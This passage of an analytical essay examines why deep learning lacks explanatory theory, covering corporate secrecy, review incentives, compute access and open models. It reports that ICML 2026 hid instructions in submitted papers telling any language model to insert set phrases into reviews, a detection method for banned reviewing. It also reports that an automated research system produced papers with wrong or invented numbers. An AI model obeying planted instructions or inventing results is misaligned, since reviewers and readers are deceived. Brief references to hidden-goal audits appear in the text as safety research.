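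Even the original promise was a rough guide to spending on explanation, because the Superalignment team's main publication was about using a weaker model to control a stronger one, which may not require anyone to understand either model. Headcounts are no better. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, says mechanistic interpretability has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full-time on the pragmatic approach. The Superalignment team had about 25 people. These figures describe a field and a single team, so they don't show what share of a company's staff or compute goes to explanation.

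### What companies no longer publish

DeepMind's early years show what a company can gain from research besides products. Someone quoted in Sifted said its first premise was that "you'd only be researching, it wouldn't be about making money". In 2022 it produced 12 per cent of the world's most-cited AI papers, more than Microsoft or Stanford, which suggests why an academic might have wanted to work there. That count covers all kinds of AI research, so it doesn't isolate the value of explanation.

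DeepMind has since begun to share less of its research. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that the company now holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Authors also often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. One current researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a former researcher as saying that DeepMind had come to care more about products and less about sharing research for the public good.

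The reason for delaying papers is commercial. After OpenAI's success with the transformer, investors worried that Google had given away its lead. Most models hold the lead for less than six months, so a paper delayed that long may have lost most of its commercial value by the time it appears. The delay is a nuisance for science, but papers that are never published do more damage. Companies have most reason to withhold papers that would help a rival train a better model. Outsiders therefore see a skewed sample of what companies know, which could make theory look less useful than it is.

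Reports on new models also give less detail than they used to. When OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and compute in 2023, it cited competition and safety. The safety argument has some merit, since a detailed recipe would help careless developers as well as careful ones. But without the number of parameters and training tokens, outsiders can't use the Chinchilla formula to check whether a model did as well as expected. Besiroglu and colleagues could correct that formula only because DeepMind had published its method and a chart of its results.

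Safety documents can arrive late as well. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a company built and tested a model. At an international summit the year before, Google had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that more documents were "forthcoming". Fortune later reported that Google published a simplified six-page card three weeks after the release. British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust.

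Interpretability research is more open, though not fully. Anyone can try the Jacobian lens on open-weight models, and Gurnee and colleagues link to a public website with examples. But people outside Anthropic would need access to Sonnet 4.5's weights to repeat the experiments on that model.

### Does interpretability mainly reassure customers?

Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University took a harsher view of what companies were buying, telling Goldblum and colleagues in 2023 that "the economic role of the interpretability method is often to placate a consumer." People are uneasy about trusting a model, usually for good reasons, so a company tells them it has used the latest interpretability method. He meant methods such as SHAP, which score how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. He said studies of whether such scores help people in real situations had been overwhelmingly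 negative, but companies marketed the methods anyway. He also thought sceptics had stopped volunteering to review papers on these methods, which left enthusiasts to approve one another's work.

Lipton's charge doesn't fit the best recent cases very well. One method turned a 0 per cent failure rate into 8 per cent, which it would not have done if it existed only to placate people. DeepMind's team said publicly that a method it had spent much of a year on was not worth the field's level of investment. The users in both cases were researchers who needed to know the answer, whereas Lipton was describing customers who wanted to feel better.

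Companies can still use good research to reassure customers. Anthropic chose the tests for Sonnet 4.5, ran them and reported the result, so customers have to trust the company selling the model. They might struggle to tell an honest audit from one meant only to reassure them.

The problem is worse for a company whose main business is interpretability. The start-up Goodfire says it can help engineer frontier systems that people understand, and rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box. It may well be right, but it would find it harder than DeepMind did to announce that its main method had produced disappointing results.

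A buyer could ask for a test with a known answer. Nanda and colleagues describe one in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and a second group had to find it. A method that passes such a test might still miss a goal that arose by accident, but there is little reason to trust a method that fails.

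## Do research incentives hold the science back?

Universities have no model to sell, so competition between companies can't explain why academics haven't produced a general theory of deep learning either. Some academics blame what their field rewards. They think researchers could explain more than they do, but that a young researcher who tries is taking a risk. The argument goes roughly as follows:

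1. A higher benchmark score is quick to show and easy to review.
2. An explanation takes longer and is harder to judge. Often the result is negative, and all the researcher can report is that a popular idea is wrong.
3. Conferences therefore accept the higher score more readily, and employers and funders look at who gets papers into conferences.
4. Students imitate the people who succeeded, and later judge other papers by the same standard.

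A reviewer with five papers to get through and a student with a year of funding left might both prefer explanations and still act this way.

### Why a score is easier to publish

In computer science, a paper at a leading conference often counts for at least as much as a journal article. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an "iron rule" of machine learning, under which the case for a new method depends largely on whether it beats the best score on a relevant benchmark. Benchmarks began as a way for funders to decide what to support. DARPA, the American military's research agency, had the money and authority to make shared tests the norm in AI, and these tests later became the main way to evaluate models.

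Reviewers can quickly see which method scored higher, but checking whether the difference is meaningful takes much longer. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) cites studies in which the choice of test set often decided which method looked better, and in which random variation between training runs could be larger than the reported gain. It is also hard to tell what caused a gain when a team changes several things at once, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla.

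Reviewers are not good at finding mistakes either. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted. An explanation needs to be correct to be useful, but if reviewers rarely notice errors, researchers may get little credit for taking care to avoid them.

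Diaz-Rodriguez also thinks reviewers reward complexity, which he calls a "complexity premium". They take a huge model or an intricate proof as a sign of depth, and see a small experiment that isolates one cause as slight. This favours large laboratories, which can afford huge models and the people to write the proofs. He bases this view on experience and other people's research, and presents no new data.

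There is less evidence on funding, and most of it comes from outside deep learning. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 study in which randomly assigned evaluators gave highly novel research proposals lower scores. It also cites a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which human evaluators were more likely to select the more novel ones. Committees evidently don't always penalize novelty, and a novel proposal isn't necessarily an attempt to explain anything.

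*Deep Learning*, an undated and unsigned page on McGill University's website, describes how students and colleagues write papers. They take a network that someone else has trained, adjust it a little, press a button and record the result on a benchmark. The page includes the question "Why have we abandoned good old fashioned science?" This is one academic's complaint, but it shows how easily a student could learn to work this way by imitation.

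### What successful papers say they value

In 2022, Birhane and colleagues recorded the values expressed in highly cited machine learning papers. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) reports that performance appeared in 96 per cent of the papers and generalisation in 89 per cent. Real-world application was an explicit value in over half.

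These figures are less damning than they look. A paper can both report performance and explain something, as the random-labels paper did. Birhane and colleagues also chose papers that were already successful, so their figures don't show which values neglected papers expressed or what reviewers rejected.

Diaz-Rodriguez writes that Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt argued in 2018 that pursuing slightly higher scores often obscured what models were learning, and that authors used complicated notation that hid their ideas. Rahimi and Recht had made a similar complaint about scores the year before.

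### Proofs about networks nobody uses

Theorists face a similar problem. They might prove something about a network that is infinitely wide or learns in infinitely small steps. The proof can be difficult and correct, and reviewers can check that it follows from its assumptions. But Diaz-Rodriguez points out that such proofs rarely predict anything measurable about real networks, so experiments can seldom show that they are wrong about those networks.

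Daniel Kunin, a theorist himself, told Imbue that theorists are drawn to problems where they can use "interesting hammers", such as stochastic differential equations. He said the data sometimes comes last, though it is probably the most important piece. In the same conversation, Jamie Simon advised newcomers to value insight over the difficulty of the theorems they prove. They presumably need that advice because something pushes them to value difficulty instead.

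Idealised mathematics can still be useful if somebody works out what it predicts. In one version of the infinitely wide network, the weights barely move during training, so a straight-line approximation describes the network:

$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$

Here $f(x;\theta)$ is the network's output for an input $x$, $\theta$ stands for its weights and $\theta_0$ for their starting values. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, so mathematicians can work out how training will go. Real networks have a finite width, so a theorem about this formula might not apply to them. But the theory implies that a real network should follow the formula early in training, that a wider one should follow it more closely, and that the match should fade as the network's internal features change. In 2019, Lee and colleagues compared ordinary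 image networks with their linear versions and found that the two matched early in training.

Diaz-Rodriguez wants more papers to start with an idea about how networks work and state its "signature", a measurable pattern that should appear in real networks if the idea is right. The researcher would then design an experiment to look for that pattern, including a control where the idea predicts no effect. A small model is often enough, and the experiment doesn't have to beat the best score.

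### A paper that reviewers might reject

Diaz-Rodriguez invents a study to show what could go wrong. The hypothesis is that attention, which relates the tokens in a text to one another, keeps a language model more firmly on the main topic as the text gets longer. If so, the model's output should resemble its prompt more closely when the prompt is longer. The imaginary researchers cut prompts of 10 to 200 tokens from 200 private documents and give them to three language models and an older kind of network that doesn't use attention. The resemblance grows with prompt length for the language models but not for the older network.

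He expects reviewers to ask why the prompts stop at 200 tokens, why the researchers didn't use the newest models, and whether the finding raises any benchmark score. He considers these questions a demand for resources, because the pattern is already visible at 200 tokens and longer prompts would cost more without adding insight.

That seems a fair answer, but a reviewer could raise a better objection. A longer prompt gives any competent writer a clearer idea of the topic, so the resemblance would probably grow with prompt length whatever the mechanism. The control doesn't rule this out, because the older network may be worse at using a long prompt. An explanation can pass the test its author designed and still be wrong, and a reviewer will notice only by thinking of a rival explanation. This makes explanations hard to review, even for someone who wants to publish more of them.

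Diaz-Rodriguez acknowledges a related worry, that researchers may unconsciously adjust a test until it confirms the story they like. He relies on clear signatures and controls to prevent this. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend preregistration, in which researchers put their prediction and method on record before running the experiment. This would make it harder to adjust a test afterwards, though it wouldn't help anyone think of the rival explanation.

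### Explanations of things that rarely happen

Explanatory work can attract a lot of attention when the puzzle is striking enough. Jeffares and van der Schaar looked at three examples: double descent, grokking and the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a large untrained network contains a smaller one that would do just as well if trained alone. By June 2025, the papers that introduced these ideas had 7,272 citations between them. At the 2024 editions of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three of the main machine learning conferences, 389 accepted papers mentioned at least one of them by name.

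A paper can mention a topic without studying it, but these numbers make it hard to believe that the field has no interest in explanation. Jeffares and van der Schaar complain instead that the puzzles hardly ever come up in practice. Double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models scale, and standard ways of preventing overfitting remove it. Researchers see grokking mostly on small artificial tasks. The original method for finding a lottery ticket required training the large network first, which defeats the purpose. Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the hypothesis, has since said that he doesn't think people should be working on lottery tickets, though he still sees lessons in the paper about how to do science.

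A researcher can also explain a puzzle correctly without learning anything. To show this, Jeffares and van der Schaar rounded the weights of some networks and counted the prime numbers among them. The count tracked performance on new examples through both double descent and grokking. It fits the data as a theory, but an engineer would waste time trying to improve a network by changing its number of prime weights.

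They would rather use such puzzles to test broad theories. Double descent, for example, tests the textbook account of overfitting, which matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for a larger model. Research on grokking also led one group to find and fix a numerical instability in the step that turns a network's scores into probabilities.

But Jeffares and van der Schaar judge explanations partly by whether they help improve performance, while Diaz-Rodriguez wants to reward good ideas even if they don't. A conference that applied the usefulness test strictly could end up favouring higher scores again. The random-labels paper would easily have passed a test of breadth, because it ruled out several general theories at once, but it didn't offer engineers a better network, and its usefulness would have been harder to predict. Jeffares and van der Schaar reply that researchers can estimate usefulness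 better than chance, though they accept that an idea may take a very long time to prove useful.

### More papers than people can read

Reviewers have less and less time to weigh such questions. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. ICLR collected 76,139 reviews for 19,525 papers in 2026, or almost four per paper. If ICML collected as many per paper, each of its 17,886 reviewers would have had more than five papers to read. Many of them were authors who had to review for the conference to have their own work considered.

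Language models make papers easier to write, and *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) finds growing use of them in papers and reviews at ICLR. Some systems now run the experiments and write the whole paper. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of an early system, Sakana's AI Scientist, in which coding errors ruined five of 12 experiments and four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers. Newer systems probably make fewer such mistakes, but those that remain can be hard to see. In a 2026 audit of two systems, checking the manuscript alone detected problems with 53.7 per cent accuracy, and checking records of the work as well raised this to 81.5 per cent.

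This is especially bad for explanatory papers, because a reader has to know that the conclusion follows from what the researchers did. A reviewer who sees only a polished manuscript may not be able to tell whether it does.

Some obvious errors also get through peer review. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, the company GPTZero checked 4,841 papers that NeurIPS had accepted in 2025 and found at least 100 invented citations across 51 of them. At least three reviewers had read each paper. GPTZero has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells software that detects invented citations. Only about 1 per cent of the papers were affected, and an invented citation doesn't show that a paper's results are false, but it does suggest that nobody looked up the references.

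Reviewers use language models too. To detect this, ICML 2026 hid instructions in the papers it sent out, telling any language model to include particular phrases in its review, according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) says the organisers flagged about 1 per cent of reviews this way and rejected 497 papers because reviewers had broken a ban they had explicitly accepted.

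It is less clear whether reviewers' use of language models changes which papers are accepted. Kim and colleagues ran a randomised experiment at the same conference. Some reviewers could not use language models, while others could use them to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. The acceptance rate was 27.0 per cent under the first policy and 26.5 per cent under the second, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32.

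Reviewers didn't follow the rules closely, so the two groups differed less than the organisers intended. In an anonymous survey, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5 per cent of the others admitted at least one forbidden use. The experiment compared a ban with limited help, so it doesn't show what would happen if reviewers left the whole review to a language model. Other researchers, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that language models give more weight than human experts to technical validity and less to novelty. In another test, some automated reviewers accepted up to 82 per cent of papers that described experiments nobody had run.

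### How bad habits could persist

Liu and colleagues built a mathematical model of how authors and reviewers might encourage each other's shortcuts. Authors choose between acceptance-oriented research, which they design to please reviewers, and exploratory research, which is less certain to win recognition. Reviewers choose between a careful review and a quick one based on superficial signs of quality. An author's expected reward is

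$U = Bp(y) - c, \qquad p(y) = (1-y)\,p_{\text{careful}} + y\,p_{\text{quick}}$

- $B$ is what an accepted paper is worth to the author.
- $c$ is the cost of producing the paper.
- $y$ is the share of reviews that are quick.
- $p_{\text{careful}}$ and $p_{\text{quick}}$ are the paper's chances of acceptance under each kind of review.

In a made-up example, an accepted paper is worth 10 points. Producing an acceptance-oriented paper subtracts 1 point, and producing an exploratory one subtracts 3. Careful reviewers accept 20 per cent of acceptance-oriented papers and 50 per cent of exploratory ones. Quick reviewers accept 35 per cent and 25 per cent, respectively.

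| Share of quick reviews | Reward for acceptance-oriented research | Reward for exploratory research |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 2.5 | −0.5 |

Researchers gain more from acceptance-oriented work than from exploratory work once more than 25 per cent of reviews are quick, even though careful reviewers still strongly prefer exploratory work. If software halves the effort an acceptance-oriented paper takes, the threshold falls to 12.5 per cent.

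In the model, reviewers can make this worse. If low-effort papers add to the workload, a quick review saves more time, so more reviewers choose it, which in turn encourages low-effort papers. Under some conditions, the community can then settle into either of two stable states, one with exploratory research and careful reviews, the other with neither. In the bad state, an author who switches to exploratory work is likely to be worse off, and a reviewer who starts reading carefully mainly gets more work. Small reforms may fail for this reason, while a large temporary one could push the community past the tipping point, after which it would no longer be needed.

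Liu and colleagues present the model as a warning and don't claim to know which state any real conference is in. Their basic version also assumes that a conference can accept any number of papers. If places are limited, many low-effort papers would lower everyone's chances of acceptance, including those of the people who write them.

### What conferences are changing

Some reforms are under way. NeurIPS (2026) now asks authors to say what kind of contribution their paper makes. Besides "General", they can choose "Theory", "Use-Inspired", "Concept & Feasibility" or "Negative Results". "Negative Results" is for papers whose main contribution is understanding why something didn't work, and "Concept & Feasibility" is for very new ideas that are too broad to test fully in one paper. The reviewing guidelines list the same types, so reviewers have less excuse for rejecting a negative result because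 it doesn't improve a score. But NeurIPS says it will set a high bar for originality and significance in both "Negative Results" and "Concept & Feasibility", and it expects most papers to choose "General".

Researchers can avoid conference deadlines by submitting to journals, which take submissions all year round. NeurIPS is presenting 88 journal papers in 2026, including 64 from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. This gives authors who choose a journal some of the visibility of a conference, but 88 is less than 2 per cent of the number of papers NeurIPS accepted in 2025.

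Diaz-Rodriguez would mostly change the instructions to reviewers, telling them not to reject a paper mainly because it lacks a record score or a fully general theorem, and not to ask for a larger model when the paper makes no claim about large models. These changes require almost no resources. By Liu and colleagues' reasoning, though, they may achieve little unless reviewers gain something by reading carefully. Liu and colleagues suggest careful audits and rewards for good reviewing.

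Jeffares and van der Schaar want conferences to give more credit for exploratory studies, which establish exactly when a phenomenon occurs before anyone tries to explain it. They also want researchers to share code that reproduces each phenomenon, so that new teams don't have to start from scratch.

### What benchmarks got right

Defenders of benchmarks can point out that the field was not better off without them. In 1966 Seymour Papert of MIT proposed to build a visual system in one summer, and for decades AI researchers could make large promises with no shared way to check them. Benchmarks also gave researchers who disagreed about other things a common problem to work on. Other sciences have adopted the same approach, as in the CASP competition, which measured how well DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict protein structures.

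A benchmark can also help an unpopular idea survive. If LeCun is right that researchers neglected neural networks because nobody could prove they would work, the field was rewarding the wrong thing long before leaderboards became dominant. The 2012 ImageNet result changed people's minds because the score was public and very hard to dismiss. If conferences gave less weight to scores, they might adopt a worse standard, such as whether a method can be proved to work.

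Benchmarks can also serve explanation. The random-labels experiment was easy to understand and repeat partly because it used a standard set of photographs.

### Do prizes show that the rewards are fine?

Explanatory and theoretical papers do win prizes. NeurIPS gave its 2025 best-paper and runner-up awards to seven papers, including work on the theory of diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, lists two outstanding papers, neither of which mentions a record score in its title. One reconsiders whether producing words in any order helps a diffusion language model, and the other is about accurate sampling from diffusion models.

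Prizes are a weak test, though. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, and about one in 750 of them won an award. A student who needs two accepted papers to get a job will care more about what ordinary reviewers want than what a prize committee likes. A proof about diffusion models may also be the kind of theory that Diaz-Rodriguez thinks already gets enough credit.

### Rewards or difficulty?

The field may have few good explanations because they are hard to find, not because anyone discourages them. When Kunin and Simon spoke to Imbue, they blamed complexity, as their paper does, rather than incentives. Simon thought earlier theorists had worked on questions that left out the messiness of real training and data, partly because modern deep learning didn't exist yet.

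This view has some historical support. When learning theory had more prestige than neural networks, researchers had strong incentives to prove theorems, but they still didn't arrive at a theory that explains deep networks. Even when a lot of money depended on the answer, researchers took four years to work out in detail why the first scaling laws led to bad recommendations.

However, time and freedom seem to have helped this group. In the conversation, Simon said that most of them had reached a point in their careers that gave them time for this work, and Kunin said that most had just finished their doctorates. They planned their paper at a retreat, where they had gone to share ideas and not to produce a new technical result. But they already wanted to work on theory, so we can't tell from their example what other researchers would do with the same freedom.

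The new NeurIPS categories may provide better evidence. If rewards have been the main obstacle, researchers should already have good negative results that they had nowhere to send, and the category for them should fill up quickly. If the main obstacle is difficulty, strong submissions should remain rare. The high bar for acceptance will make the outcome harder to interpret, because a short list of accepted papers could mean that few were good or that reviewers still didn't want them. NeurIPS could help by publishing the number of submissions and acceptances in each category.

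## Are computing power, access and sheer difficulty bigger obstacles?

Even if conferences rewarded explanations generously, other obstacles could slow the science down. A researcher might not have the computers to test an explanation, or might need training records that only the model's owner has. Deep learning may also just be very hard to explain.

### Who has the computers

Companies and universities did roughly equal amounts of AI research until the early 2000s. In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published figures showing how far the balance had shifted towards companies, and Eastwood reports the main ones in *Study*, an article for MIT's business school. About 70 per cent of people with a doctorate in AI took jobs in industry, up from 20 per cent two decades earlier. Companies built 96 per cent of the largest models, and their models were on average 29 times as large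 as universities'. In 2021, US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI research, the amount Google spent on DeepMind alone in 2019.

The gap has not closed since. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies produced 87, universities produced one, and the two produced five jointly. The count comes from a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand, choosing models that advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or attracted many citations. A small network trained to test a theory would rarely qualify. These figures show that universities can't compete at building leading models, but they are weak evidence of whether universities can explain how models learn.

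Thompson does think the gap affects basic research. He told Eastwood that in the drug industry, universities can find new drug targets at a reasonable cost and companies can pay for the clinical trials. The work is harder to divide in AI, because anyone who wants to add a new function to ChatGPT has to build on the whole existing model. This is a good point about making a better chatbot, but it applies less to research on why networks generalise, which often needs only a small model.

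Even modest experiments need chips, though, and universities are short of graphics chips, the kind most often used for AI. By 2023, academics in Canada wanted 25 times as many as in 2013, but the national research computing platform could supply only about a fifth of what they asked for. A large training run also needs engineers who can restart it when hardware fails, and a university group may not have any.

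The rule for training compute, $C \approx 6ND$, gives a rough idea of what such a shortage rules out. Suppose a group has eight chips to itself, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of the rated speed of an Nvidia H100. Together the chips do about 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day.

| Parameters | Tokens | One training run | Ten training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 300 billion | 11 hours | 5 days |
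| 1 billion | 300 billion | 6.5 days | 9 weeks |
| 12 billion | 300 billion | 11 weeks | 2.1 years |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 5.8 years | 58 years |

The group could do a thorough experiment on a small language model within a week, but training Chinchilla, a model from 2022, even once would take it longer than a doctorate takes. These estimates are optimistic for both models, because very small models use chips less efficiently and a model of Chinchilla's size would not normally fit in the memory of eight chips during training.

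### Which questions need a large model?

Many questions about learning don't require large models. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that trained hundreds of small models and linked particular patterns of attention to how each model handled unfamiliar data. In another study, researchers changed when, during training, a language model developed an internal record of sentence structure. This confirmed that the record led to a later jump in the model's grammatical ability. An experiment like that depends more on control over training than on the model's size.

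Results from small models can also carry over to large ones if a theory says what to adjust. The theory behind μTransfer splits the learning rate $\eta$ into two parts:

$\eta = \eta_0 \cdot w^{c}$

Here $w$ is the width of the network, $c$ is an exponent given by the theory, and $\eta_0$ is a number that engineers find by experiment. The best learning rate normally falls as a network gets wider, but with the right exponents the best $\eta_0$ hardly changes. Simon and colleagues note that the theory, which assumes infinite width, doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths.

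Other questions need a large model, but researchers can use one that has already been trained. For example, networks trained separately, some on pictures and some on text, seem to represent the world more similarly the larger they are. Researchers noticed this only because companies had scaled up their models, but anyone can look for it in models they download.

The shortage of chips most hinders research into how training shapes a large model. In 2023 Biderman and other researchers tried to predict which exact passages a large language model would memorise. Predictions based on smaller models trained on the same text were not good enough. Partly trained versions of the large model gave better predictions, but producing them means starting the expensive training run. Biderman and colleagues still list the problem as unsolved.

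### Who else pays for the work?

Some money for theory comes from outside the frontier companies. The Simons Foundation's project on the physics of learning will pay for research and hold workshops and summer schools. Surya Ganguli, who leads it, hopes to bring a new generation of physicists into the field. The Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences says that the project will share all its findings and publish them in peer-reviewed journals. Imbue paid for the retreat where Simon and colleagues began their paper, and says in its announcement of the paper that it is committed to supporting this research. These accounts don't include the amount either organisation contributed.

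Other backers appear in acknowledgements. One of Biderman's co-authors, Naomi Saphra, has a grant for technical AI safety research from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. A gift from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative Foundation helped establish the Harvard institute that also supported the work. These backers have different reasons for funding the research, including safety and curiosity about natural intelligence, so support for it doesn't depend on a single goal.

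Public spending on AI research is easier to count, but it is harder to tell how much of it goes toward a theory of deep learning. In 2023 the US government announced $140 million from the National Science Foundation for seven AI research institutes, an average of $20 million each. That money covers many kinds of AI research.

Ahmed suggested to Eastwood that countries could share the cost, as European governments do at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. He wanted more representative models and more opportunities for talented people outside the main centres. A shared laboratory could also help the science of training by doing one large run and letting everyone study the records.

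The same year, Goldblum and colleagues asked their experts a blunter question: "Are academics screwed?" Kyunghyun Cho answered only "No." Preetum Nakkiran said it depended on how you define an academic. Max Welling thought that academics might be "playing a different game", working on theoretical and exploratory problems while companies handle the engineering of scale. Alex Smola of the company Boson AI agreed that universities could take risks that companies find difficult, but warned that deep learning was starting to resemble experimental physics, where you need a lot of capital before you can do anything.

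Zachary Lipton's comparison with web search is the most useful. Universities once did the most exciting research on search, but they fell far behind after Google arrived, and the academics moved on to other subjects, including neural networks. So universities can lose a subject to industry and still do important work elsewhere, but that work doesn't replace public research on the subject they lost.

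Most of these experts worked at universities and had reason to defend them, and they spoke before companies began spending heavily on reinforcement learning. But none of them claimed that a lack of chips made it impossible to study how networks learn.

### Why released weights are not enough

Open-weight models give outsiders a finished network, which is enough to study what it does. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to ask why a model developed a behaviour. Answering that requires the training data, checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and several runs of the same experiment.

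The need for access to training data is clearest in research on memorisation. The researchers who built Pythia, a set of open language models, predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise text that came late in its training. Their first experiments suggested that the order made no difference, but other researchers later confirmed the prediction with better methods. Nobody could have tested it with only the finished weights, because they would not have known which text the model was trained on or when.

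Checkpoints can show that a feature of the finished model is left over from earlier in training. Some neurons in image networks respond mainly to one class of object, which made them look like a promising route to understanding the network. Researchers found that such neurons damage performance, and a later study explained this by showing that they are remnants of an early stage of training. Someone who saw only the final weights could easily have mistaken these neurons for an important part of how the network works.

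Training a model several times lets researchers separate what training reliably produces from accidents. Each run starts with different random weights and may use the data in a different order. When researchers compared models of several sizes at many points in training, they found that the general mechanism for a task stayed the same, but the neurons involved changed considerably. A claim that neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects may therefore be true of only one model at one point in training. Sparse autoencoders can also find different features in the same model if they start from different random numbers.

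Companies rarely release what outsiders need to study their models. Stanford HAI found that developers of 80 of the 95 notable models in 2025 did not release the training code, and only four models had open-source training code. In 2020, about as many models had open-source code as had unreleased code. A code release doesn't include the data or checkpoints, so these figures probably overstate how many models outsiders could study properly.

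Opening the largest models to outside researchers would not by itself give them repeated training runs to compare. Training one of these models costs so much that a company has little reason to do it ten times to see what varies, so its own researchers probably don't have those runs either.

### What open projects provide

A few projects publish nearly everything. In 2023 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released Pythia, a set of 16 models for studying how language models develop. The models have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters and were trained on public text in the same order, and EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints of each. The Allen Institute for AI releases the data, code and checkpoints of its OLMo models. Marin, a project that began at Stanford, also publishes its experiments as they run, including those that fail.

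These models are less capable than the best commercial ones. Stanford HAI reports that Olmo 3 scored 78.1 per cent on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, while four closed models scored between 91.3 and 95.7 per cent. Olmo still did well for its size. A version with 32 billion parameters is nearly 90 times smaller than xAI's Grok 4. Stanford HAI attributes Olmo's performance to the careful selection of training text and the removal of duplicates.

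A single mathematics test may understate the gap between Olmo and the closed models, because the closed models were already close to the maximum score. Companies have also released stronger models since. Whether the gap matters depends on the research question. A researcher studying how a network memorises text can learn a lot from Pythia, but one who wants to explain the newest commercial model's behaviour can't assume that an open model developed in the same way.

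The open projects also provide a rough test of whether lack of access holds the science back. If it does, research should speed up where data and checkpoints become available. Work on memorisation fits this prediction, since much of it uses Pythia, but research on gender bias doesn't. Biderman and colleagues say that sets of models suitable for studying how bias develops have existed for years, but that bias researchers have yet to build on them.

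Those researchers have plenty to do. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession as often as they appear in official employment statistics. Making the training pictures match the statistics isn't enough, and no current training method gives the desired result. Here the models were available and the question was practical, so something other than access must have kept researchers away. Biderman works at EleutherAI and helped build Pythia, so she has a reason to want more people to use such models. That makes her admission that one field has ignored them more credible.

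### Hard even when nothing is hidden

The small networks in the random-labels experiment are a good test of Simon and colleagues' view that the obstacle is complexity, not missing information. Anyone with one modern graphics chip can train them, keep every checkpoint and repeat the run a hundred times. Ten years after that experiment, researchers still disagree about why such networks generalise, and a shortage of chips or records can't explain that disagreement.

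Deep learning is hard to explain partly because of the data. Under the no-free-lunch theorem, no single way of learning can do well on completely arbitrary data. Deep learning must therefore succeed because pictures, speech and text have some structure in common, and a theory of deep learning has to describe that structure. Simon and colleagues invite doubters to write down a function that tells dogs from cats using only pixel values. They say people invented deep learning because this is so difficult.

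Lipton thinks this difficulty is older than deep learning. Engineers used to design features by hand, such as a measure of the edges in a picture, and then give them to a simple learning algorithm. Theorists could explain the algorithm, but they had no good account of what made a feature useful. Practitioners used to say that one great feature mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. A deep network learns its own features, so a theory of deep learning also has to explain what makes a feature useful.

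A more basic problem, according to Nakkiran, is that researchers haven't defined what the theory would be about. If "deep network" includes every possible arrangement of layers and connections, some networks could imitate any computer program, and the theory would have to cover everything a computer can learn. If it includes only the designs in use today, the theory would describe transformers or some other current type and might not apply to the next one invented. Nobody has a definition that covers all the reasonable designs, including future ones, and excludes the rest. "Natural data" also lacks a definition. Everyone can give examples of it, but mathematicians need a definition to prove theorems about it.

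A science can start without settled definitions. Nakkiran himself gives the example of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. The law was only approximate and had no physical justification until much later, but it helped lead to thermodynamics. He thinks deep learning researchers should accept rough theories like this as a first step.

There is also some evidence that the exact definition may matter less than he feared. When researchers trained image generators with quite different designs and started them from the same random noise, the generators produced nearly identical pictures. If many designs learn the same thing, a theory may be able to ignore many of their differences. Simon and colleagues find this encouraging, but admit that nobody knows how widely it holds and that claims about similar internal representations depend heavily on how one measures similarity.

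Some people doubt that there is much to find. Smola called understanding this kind of function in general "mission impossible". Biderman and colleagues answer that researchers can still use partial theories to predict what to expect, and that genetics and thermodynamics made progress with processes that involve a great deal of chance. Simon and colleagues add that major sciences have usually taken at least several decades to develop, and that many of the systems most worth studying are only a few years old. Their point is reasonable, but it makes the claim of difficulty hard to refute, because any further delay would seem to confirm it.

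### Comparing the four explanations

Each explanation predicts something that the others don't, at least in principle:

| Main obstacle | What we would expect | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Researchers with time and freedom explain much more than those who need quick publications. | Freed from deadlines, Simon and colleagues produced a research programme, but they already wanted to do theory. There is no good comparison group. |
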